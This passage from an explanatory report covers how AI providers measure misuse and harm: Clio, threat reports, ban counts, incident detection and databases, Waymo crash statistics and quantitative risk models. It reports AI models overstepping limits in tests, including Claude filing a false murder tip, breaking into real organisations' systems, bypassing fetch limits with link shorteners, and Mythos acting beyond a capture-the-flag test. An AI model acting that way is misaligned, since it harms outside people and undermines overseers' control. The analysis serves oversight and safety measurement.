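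Ordinary runs also discard any group with too few accounts or conversations. This protects individuals, but it would hide a lone offender or a small ring. So when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Users get much less privacy in these runs, so the reassuring audit results should not be applied to them.

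With Clio, Anthropic can find misuse that no single conversation reveals. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and the company removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

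Clio can also be used to check the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each group with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But in one group of role-play conversations that the model rated as concerning, the classifiers flagged only 31%. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal misuse that both the model and the classifiers miss. On 200 conversations that people also rated, the correlation between their ratings and the model's was 0.84.

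Clio cannot determine what a user intends. Two people could have identical conversations with the pharmacy's assistant about which medicines are dangerous together, one to protect an elderly parent and the other to poison someone. An investigator might learn more from the rest of each account's history, but sometimes there is no further evidence. The base-rate example has the same problem, because it assumes that somebody knows which 100 conversations are malicious. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups.

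Clio is also unsuited to detecting rare events, because a single request for help with a weapon does not form a pattern. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove the absence of a behaviour. The provider still depends on classifiers that check each conversation for harms that a single conversation could cause.

### What threat reports count

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has case studies in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's output without permission). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

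That choice can skew the proportions in the report. In most of the cyber operations it describes, for example, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of merely answering questions. Such cases are more likely to be included because they are more novel, so their share of all cyber misuse could be far lower.

Anthropic also found no misuse of its Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of distillation. It cites these models' safeguards, which may well be part of the reason. But Fable came out only in June 2026, so it was available for about a third of the period. The finding also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

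OpenAI's reports count operations, or clusters of accounts that the company believes belong together. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes one. The October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation.

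OpenAI also rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far a message spreads and what effect it has. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operation was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted.

Unlike most providers' figures, this rating concerns effects in the world, but it applies to the whole operation and not just to ChatGPT's part in it. An operation can therefore receive a high rating even if ChatGPT helped it little. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the operation published appeared to be original research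 by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

Ratings also depend on evidence that can be hard to interpret. In October 2024 OpenAI rated another operation Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". By August 2025 the operation's main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

Google draws on a wider range of evidence. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May by Google Threat Intelligence Group, combines observations of Gemini with the group's own research and with Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. Mandiant is Google's incident-response business. In one case, Google believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Because the evidence extends beyond Gemini, the report can describe misuse of any company's model, but it is not a count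 of Gemini misuse.

Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report in July 2026 on a method of data theft. According to Anthropic, one of the groups in its own September report used the same method, so adding up the companies' cases might count some operations twice. Case studies also don't measure overall use, so even a careful count would not show whether misuse was growing faster than ordinary use.

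### What does a rise in bans mean?

Ban counts cover far more accounts than threat reports do. The table shows the figures that Anthropic has published every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
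| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic does not explain the rise or break the figure down by reason.

If no accounts are banned by mistake, the number of bans is the number of accounts, times the share that break the rules, times the chance that the provider catches them. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 1% of them break the rules, and it catches half of those. It bans 50,000 accounts and misses another 50,000. If either the number of accounts or the share of rule-breakers doubles, it will ban 100,000 and miss 100,000. If it instead learns to catch every offender, it will ban 100,000 and miss none. Bans can therefore double while undetected misuse either doubles or disappears. In the misuse formula, more users raise N, more harmful intent raises a, and better detection lowers s.

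In August 2025 Anthropic gave violations of its Usage Policy as the grounds for a ban, but its page for the second half of 2025 also mentions its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Some of the 11.4 million banned accounts may therefore belong to people who did nothing harmful with Claude but used it from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. It is unclear whether the earlier figures included such bans.

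One operator can also control many accounts. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) refers to more than 15,000 "users" in a distillation campaign against OpenAI, but these were accounts, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* treats as parts of a single coordinated effort. If an operator replaces each banned account with a new one, faster enforcement will increase bans without reducing the number of operators.

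Most bans probably have little to do with the grave harms described in the threat reports. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In 2025 it banned 2.14 million accounts in total, more than 2,500 times as many, though the 832 may not include every account banned for cyber misuse.

Appeals give some idea of how many bans are mistaken. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of all bans in that period. This is probably too low an estimate of the mistakes, because most banned users never appealed. Applying the 11% success rate of appeals to every ban would give 1.2 million mistakes, which is probably too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The rise in the success rate from 3% to 11% suggests that detection became less precise as it expanded, though more lenient reviewers could have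 had the same effect.

### Estimating how common misuse is

A provider could instead draw conversations at random and have people judge them by fixed criteria. This would estimate prevalence, the share of all conversations that involve misuse, including misuse the classifiers missed. It works well for common kinds of misuse. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is spam, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten. If reviewers find ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Repeating the sampling every few months would reveal any large change.

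Measuring rare misuse requires far larger samples. To estimate a share of 1 in 100,000 to within 20% either way, reviewers would have to find about 96 cases, which means reading about 9.6 million conversations.

Checking only the flagged conversations would be much quicker, but it would not show what the classifier had missed. Suppose reviewers also read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse. At the usual 95% confidence, as many as 3 in 10,000 could still be malicious, or 3,000 of the 10 million. The provider could not rule out that its classifier, which found 95 cases, was missing 97% of all misuse.

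A better design is to sample more heavily from conversations that look suspicious and correct for this afterwards. If reviewers read 1 in 10 of the conversations with high classifier scores and 1 in 1,000 of the others, each case of misuse they find counts as 10 in the high-scoring group and 1,000 in the rest. This saves a lot of reading when the scores are informative. But a single case in the low-scoring group would add 1,000 to the estimate, so the estimate is unstable for misuse that the classifier is bad at recognising.

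Language models could do most of the reading. At the price Tamkin and colleagues give for Clio, processing 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900. People would still need to check a sample and correct the total, as with the synthetic labels for the hospital's risk score.

A provider can also measure its detection rate directly by having a red team misuse the service and counting how many of the team's accounts it catches. If it catches half of those accounts and bans 50,000 real offenders, it can estimate that there are about 100,000 offenders in total. This assumes that real offenders are as easy to catch as the red team, which is doubtful for the most skilled ones. But even a rough detection rate, published with each ban count, would help outsiders tell whether a rise in bans reflects better enforcement or more misuse.

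### What providers cannot see

All of these methods need access to the conversations. The developer of an open-weight model can't see conversations on copies that other people run, and it can't ban anyone from using those copies. If a person banned from Claude moves to such a model, Anthropic's figures will improve while the harm stays the same.

Providers cannot search all past conversations, even those that ran on their own servers. Some customers have agreements that the provider won't retain their data, and Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio's safety runs. Tamkin and colleagues' published results cover only free and individual paid accounts on Claude's website, so they don't show how businesses use the model. Without stored data, a provider could still run a classifier on each request as it arrives. But if it learned of a new kind of misuse in June,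 it could not search for it in unstored conversations from May.

Harm can also be spread over several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. One company might receive a request for a translation and another a request for a website, neither of which looks harmful alone. The same can happen within one company if the requests come from different accounts and nothing connects them.

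Sharing information can fill some of these gaps, and Anthropic says it passed on intelligence from its September cases to authorities and other companies where appropriate. Investigators can also start with the victims, as Mandiant does when it responds to a break-in. This can uncover an attack whichever model the attackers used, and even if its developer keeps no logs. However, the traces on a victim's computer may not show whether the attackers used AI.

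## How are failures found, and what do incident figures say about harm?

Many of the failures that worry an AI company involve no attacker. A system can do damage because it misread a task or because someone set it up incorrectly. The company may learn of such a failure from its own alerts and logs, or from a user, a victim, an outside researcher or a journalist.

Alerts find failures fastest, but only failures that somebody expected. Logs let staff search later for failures that nobody anticipated. After OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems during a security test in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests for similar incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that the company checked more than 141,000 runs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Evidence of the earliest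 case had been in the logs since April, about three months before anyone looked for it.

Staff can search only the logs they have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so a lack of alerts from those platforms would not have been evidence that there was no misuse.

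Some monitors also read a model's visible reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning is becoming less informative.

Victims can report a failure only if they notice it, and they may not know that an AI system was responsible. Outside researchers can also look for failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" challenge, where it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

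Journalists sometimes test AI systems themselves. In 2024, reporters at The Markup found that New York City's chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. More often, journalists report what someone else has found, and most public counts of AI incidents are built from their articles.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, saying it remembered someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) adds that Claude had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but these did not rule out sending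 a form.

Customers had been using this model since the previous autumn, but in this case Anthropic was running it for its own purposes. Even so, the people affected were outside the company and had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four categories of behaviour. The tip falls under one of them, submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should have stopped.

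Anthropic's report doesn't give enough information to estimate how often this happens. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. The rate matters because one false tip in a hundred tasks would call for a very different response from one in ten million.

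The severity was low because the tip never reached a detective. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found it in their records, marked as spam. Officials have not explained why it was marked that way, so it is unclear whether another false tip would be. If it had gone through, investigators might have wasted time on it or called a grieving family about a witness who did not exist. A severity rating based only on what happened treats the error as minor, even though the spam marking, rather than anything Claude did, prevented this harm.

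Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after a detection delay of 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay of two months "unacceptable". Users also complained about faults in ChatGPT and Claude in 2025 and 2026, but the companies reversed each of those in less than 72 days. Those faults annoyed thousands of people, while this one had a single recipient, who didn't notice it.

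Delay in detecting a failure matters most when the failure repeats. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 forms a day and two of them are false. If the company notices after three days, it has six false forms to track down. If it notices after 72 days, it has 144. The failure is equally frequent and severe in both cases, but the total harm is 24 times as great in the second. If the failure is a single irreversible act, detecting it sooner helps only with the clean-up.

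Published delays also tend to be too short, because they leave out failures that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, reports that the first scan of the company's security tests missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across them in August, while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in dating from January. This raised the longest known delay from about three months to about seven.

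The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search was much more thorough than the first, but a Claude model might overlook behaviour that Claude models consider normal.

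The rate of such break-ins depends on which transcripts one divides by:

| Events | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 break-ins | 141,000 security-test transcripts in the first scan | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 break-ins | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 break-ins | 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 1 in 120 million |

The last rate is over 2,500 times lower than the first, mainly because Claude had no opportunity to break into anything in most of the 481 million transcripts. AISI's rate of 9 in 43, about one in five, is higher than all of them, but it covers a wider range of unsanctioned actions in one challenge with the internet deliberately switched on. With only 43 runs, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. None of these figures is the rate for an ordinary customer's agent.

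Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that a new monitoring tool works reliably. Rijo reports that the tool blocked every case Anthropic described. This is weak evidence that the tool will catch new failures, which may look different from the cases Anthropic already knew about.

### What the incident databases count

Three public projects try to track AI incidents across all companies. The AI Incident Database is a volunteer-supported archive that began in 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor. The AI Incident Tracker, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analyses the AI Incident Database.

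| Project | What it counts | Where the cases come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part | Reports, mostly news articles, that people submit and editors review |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could | Software that scans the news and groups articles about the same event |
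| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's cases, sorted by cause, type of risk and severity | A language model that reads the database's reports |

The three would treat the Philadelphia tip differently. It could enter the AI Incident Database as a near miss, whereas the OECD might class it as a hazard, since nobody was hurt. The MIT tracker would not add a case of its own, so a rise in both the database and the tracker is only one piece of evidence. An editor could record Anthropic's report on 9 October as one incident or several, depending on how they divide it.

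The tip could not have appeared in any of them until that day. News coverage determines most of what they contain. A robotaxi that hits a cyclist will probably be reported the same day, but a patient who gets bad advice about blood thinners from a chatbot at home may never learn what went wrong. Journalists also prefer new stories. The hundredth lawyer to cite an invented case gets less attention than the first, so coverage of a failure can decline even as it becomes more common.

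Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, up 56% from 2023. The count does not account for how much AI was used, so it does not show whether AI became more dangerous to use. Incidents per use fell by almost half if use tripled over the year, but rose by a quarter if use grew by only a quarter. The whole increase could also have come from more reporters covering AI, or more volunteers entering articles in the database. Counts of banned accounts are ambiguous in much the same way.

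The totals are also small compared with the amount of AI use. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI every week in 2024, so it seems very unlikely that it did harm only 233 times that year. The figure is better read as a count of the harms and near misses that were reported in the news.

The databases are still useful for learning what kinds of failure occur. A hospital about to buy a transcription tool can look up how similar tools have gone wrong, and it needs good descriptions more than complete totals. The MIT tracker's severity ratings help with sorting, but the model that assigns them can rate only the harm described in the news article it reads.

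### A system with a denominator

Driverless cars are a rare case in which the public can compare harm with use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The comparison with human drivers works in three steps:

1. Count the crashes of a given kind that involved a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault. The company has to report crashes to the US road-safety regulator, and the release notes from Waymo (2025) show that it builds its figures on those reports and offers the data for download.
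2. Estimate how often human drivers have such crashes per mile in the same areas.
3. Multiply this rate by Waymo's miles to find how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo finds that 841 fewer crashes injured someone than expected, a reduction of 82%. The last two columns of this table are approximate because they are calculated from the company's rounded percentages.

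| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |

The first row is based on many crashes, but the last is based on about three, and chance could easily have made that one or eight. Even if the human benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction in serious crashes could be between about 85% and 99%, which is a large improvement at either end.

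The benchmark is most open to dispute. Human drivers don't report every crash, so any estimate of their crash rate must allow for unreported ones. Waymo also chooses where it drives, and Quartz (2026) notes that the company's cars keep to urban roads it has mapped in advance. Quartz adds that the research has passed peer review and included work with Swiss Re, a reinsurer. Waymo describes an earlier peer-reviewed paper that covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The paper found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

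The best outside check on Waymo's figures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with some 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the two figures cover different years and types of crash, so they don't contradict each other.

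Austin was the exception, with Waymo's cars crashing at a higher rate than human drivers. The company opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025, so it probably had few driverless miles there during the study, and a handful of crashes could have decided the result. The cars may also have done worse because the city was new to them. The 68% average would be much the same in either case.

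Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical of the study and observes that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Counting crashes regardless of fault is simpler, because it removes one judgement that a company might make in its own favour, but it also hides what caused each crash. In 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes. The one that was most clearly the company's fault involved a wheel that came off, and the self-driving software was not to blame.

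A dangerous mistake that causes no crash does not count against a company in figures like these. If several driverless cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway without a collision or injury, the episode would add miles but no crashes, so the company's crash rate would fall very slightly.

An earlier version of Waymo's safety page, which the company kept online, used human benchmarks for surface streets, meaning ordinary roads rather than freeways. But even an average that includes every road can hide a local problem. Suppose human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles and a fleet has 0.7 on surface streets, a reduction of 82%. If the fleet does 2% of its driving on freeways and its crash rate there is five times as high, at 3.5, the overall reduction is still 80%. A regulator who looked only at the average would see little reason to act and would miss the higher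 freeway rate.

Chatbot use has no obvious unit equivalent to miles driven. A provider could calculate harms per conversation or per completed task, but some conversations carry far more risk than others. Counting the harms is even harder, because bad advice is less visible than a car crash. Waymo can also compare its cars with human drivers because governments have recorded road crashes for decades. To make the same comparison, the pharmacy chain with the online assistant would need to know how often its own pharmacists give harmful advice.

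### What no incidents can prove

Sometimes the count is zero. If an event has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 trials with no failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

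*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Waymo has now driven almost that far, although some crashes involving its cars have killed people. The company needed years of driving in five metropolitan areas to collect enough miles for a test of this kind, and fatal crashes are common compared with the disasters that people fear from AI.

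Anthropic's large scan found nothing worse than the four break-ins in 481 million transcripts. With all 481 million as n, the ceiling on the rate of worse incidents would be about 1 in 160 million. But only 9.2 million transcripts showed signs of internet access, and with that as n the ceiling is about 1 in 3 million. If customers ran 100 million comparable sessions a month, there could be about 33 worse incidents a month at that ceiling. If the scan also missed half of such cases, the ceiling would double.

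For catastrophes, a trial is usually a year of use rather than a transcript. Suppose a type of AI system has been in use for three years without causing a catastrophe. The approximation is poor for so few trials, but the exact formula gives a ceiling of 63% a year, which rules out almost nothing. Lowering the ceiling to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. The system would not stay the same for that long, since a new model can appear within months, and the old model's record may be weak evidence about the new one.

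Suppose that the system's known incidents over those three years cost $10 million a year, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, it adds $100 million a year to the expected harm, ten times as much as all the known incidents. If the probability is 1 in a million, it adds only $100,000. Three years without a catastrophe are almost equally likely under both assumptions (99.7% and 99.9997%), so the incident record is no help in choosing between them.

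Engineers can use minor floods to estimate how often a major one will come, but extrapolating from small incidents to large ones works only if the same process produces both. A break-in that relied on weak passwords shows that a model will attack real systems when it believes it is in a simulation, and that a contractor's mistake can give it the chance. That is a reason to check every test environment for the same mistake. But an attack on a power grid would need different abilities and would meet different defences, so the number of break-ins so far can't be used to estimate how often one will happen.

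## How is the size of the risk from a model's capabilities estimated after release?

Past incidents can't give the probability of a disaster that has not happened yet, so analysts estimate the risk from what a model can do. They can test the model again, compare people who have access to it with people who don't, or describe a harmful scenario step by step, estimating the probability of each step and the loss that would result. The methods that come closer to measuring the harm itself depend more on judgement.

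### Testing the same model again

A model's capability score depends on the test conditions, including the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power available for each task. All of these can improve after release even if the model stays the same. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend repeating capability tests at fixed intervals during deployment. Testers should try to estimate the upper limit of what the model can do by putting as much effort into drawing out its abilities as real attackers would and giving it more computing power.

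A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, draws on cybersecurity tests that count success in different ways. AISI reports average success on a single attempt, while Anthropic allows eight attempts on one of its tests and OpenAI allows 16 on one of its tests. Which count matters more depends on whether an attacker can retry unnoticed. In the example above, the attacker's chance of success drops from 72% to 10% if the first failure raises the alarm.

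Extra computing power doesn't help every model. AISI let most models use up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. It limited GPT-4o to 10 million, but that model's results stopped improving long before the limit. A test with a low token limit could therefore estimate an older model's capabilities almost correctly but greatly underestimate a newer model's.

A repeated test also stops being informative once models solve almost everything in it. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes building harder and harder tests to keep up. METR has the same difficulty with tests of AI research skills. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A new test can again distinguish between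 strong models, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Epoch AI deals with this by combining many tests into one index, using models that took several of the tests to link their scales.

Even a demanding cyberattack test may leave out the defences a real system might have. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated industrial network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Quinn's report on the evaluation for the news site digit.fyi says AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

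### Comparing people with and without the model

An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance, rather than how well the model performs by itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of asking novices to simulate the main steps of an attack. Only some of them can use the model, and the uplift is the difference in success rates between the two groups. The group without the model can usually still search the internet, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little risk.

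*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

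In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. That is about four people against five, so the result is compatible with a wide range of true effects. By a simple calculation, the models could have cut the chance of success to about 0.2 times what it was without them, or raised it to about 2.8 times.

The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

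This result is decent evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It does little to rule out a smaller uplift, because a study would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. It also doesn't show how much a model helps a trained biologist, or how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice.

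The effect of a ratio of 1.4 also depends on how often an attack would succeed without the model. It adds two percentage points to a success rate of 5%, but 20 points to a rate of 50%. An uplift study therefore has to report the success rate without the model as well as the ratio, and anyone who uses its result needs a separate estimate of how many people would try the attack.

### Building a quantitative risk model

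A risk model is meant to supply those missing numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a 2025 paper on this approach, notes that capability tests measure abilities in isolation, without a clear connection to harm. It proposes linking the two through expert judgment, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

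The cyberattack model by Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, is a detailed attempt. It estimates annual economic damage in nine scenarios, which range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a state spying on another. The method, which a companion paper called *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out in full, works roughly like this:

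1. Estimate the model's four factors (attackers, attacks per attacker, chance of success and damage per success) as they would be without AI. These baseline figures come from past attacks and expert review.
2. Choose benchmark tasks that indicate how capable an AI system is, and rank them by difficulty.
3. Ask experts how each baseline figure would change if attackers had a system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
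4. Draw random values from the ranges the experts gave, multiply them together, and repeat this many times to get a distribution of total damage.

Small increases in several factors can combine into a large increase in expected damage. If AI raises the four factors by 20%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the expected damage is multiplied by 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.1, or about 2.6. An analyst who looked only at the chance of success would miss most of that increase.

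Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds.

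In seven of the nine scenarios, the model's estimate of the damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The estimate was higher still with a hypothetical system that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks.

Both the human and the simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust these numbers. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the estimated increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts were not always consistent. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline figure without it, apparently by mistake, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

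Multiplying uncertain estimates produces a more uncertain result, even when experts estimate each factor carefully. If each of four independent factors could be three times higher or lower than its best guess, their product could be about nine times higher or lower, and the top of its range would be 81 times the bottom. This is because independent uncertainties combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four equal uncertainties combine to twice the size of one.

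The averages can also be much higher than the most likely values. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an attack most likely causes $2 million of damage but could cause anything from $1 million to $15 million, the mean is $4 million. A few pessimistic experts can therefore raise the expected damage a lot. Their estimates should have some effect, because rare, very costly attacks are part of the risk, but little data exists to check whether the experts' upper limits are realistic.

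Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they run a modified open-weight model. To estimate the risk from a particular product, the provider would have to add its own estimate of how often its safeguards fail.

The risk model has also quickly become dated. In October 2025 the best AI systems solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score on Cybench, so the system that was hypothetical in 2025 now exists, at least by that measure. Nobody appears to have checked whether damage has risen as much as the experts predicted.

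### Matching safeguards to the level of risk

Campos and colleagues, also from SaferAI, propose turning risk models into rules. A developer starts with a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept. It then sets thresholds for key risk indicators (KRIs), which track the level of a risk, and key control indicators (KCIs), which track how well safeguards work. If the model reaches a KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach the matching KCI threshold. If they can't, development stops until they can.

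In their invented example, a developer tolerates a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million of economic damage. If its model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must secure it to a specified level to stay within that limit. Any two of the three values (risk tolerance, benchmark score and security level) determine the third. A developer that accepts less risk therefore needs better security at the same score or, if it cannot improve its security, has to stop at a lower score.

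The security level in this example protects against theft of the model but not against misuse by customers, so Campos and colleagues also call for other KCIs. Some measure how well safeguards work in use, such as how easily people can get around a model's refusals. Others would give positive evidence that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm, but in early 2025 no method could provide strong evidence of this kind for language models.

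The thresholds are only as reliable as the risk model they are based on. Suppose a developer tolerates $5 million of expected damage a year. Its safeguards have to prevent half the damage if its experts think the model would cause $10 million without them, but 95% if the experts think it would cause $100 million. Simulated and human experts disagreed by about that much over ransomware, so a developer could greatly change its obligations by choosing different experts.

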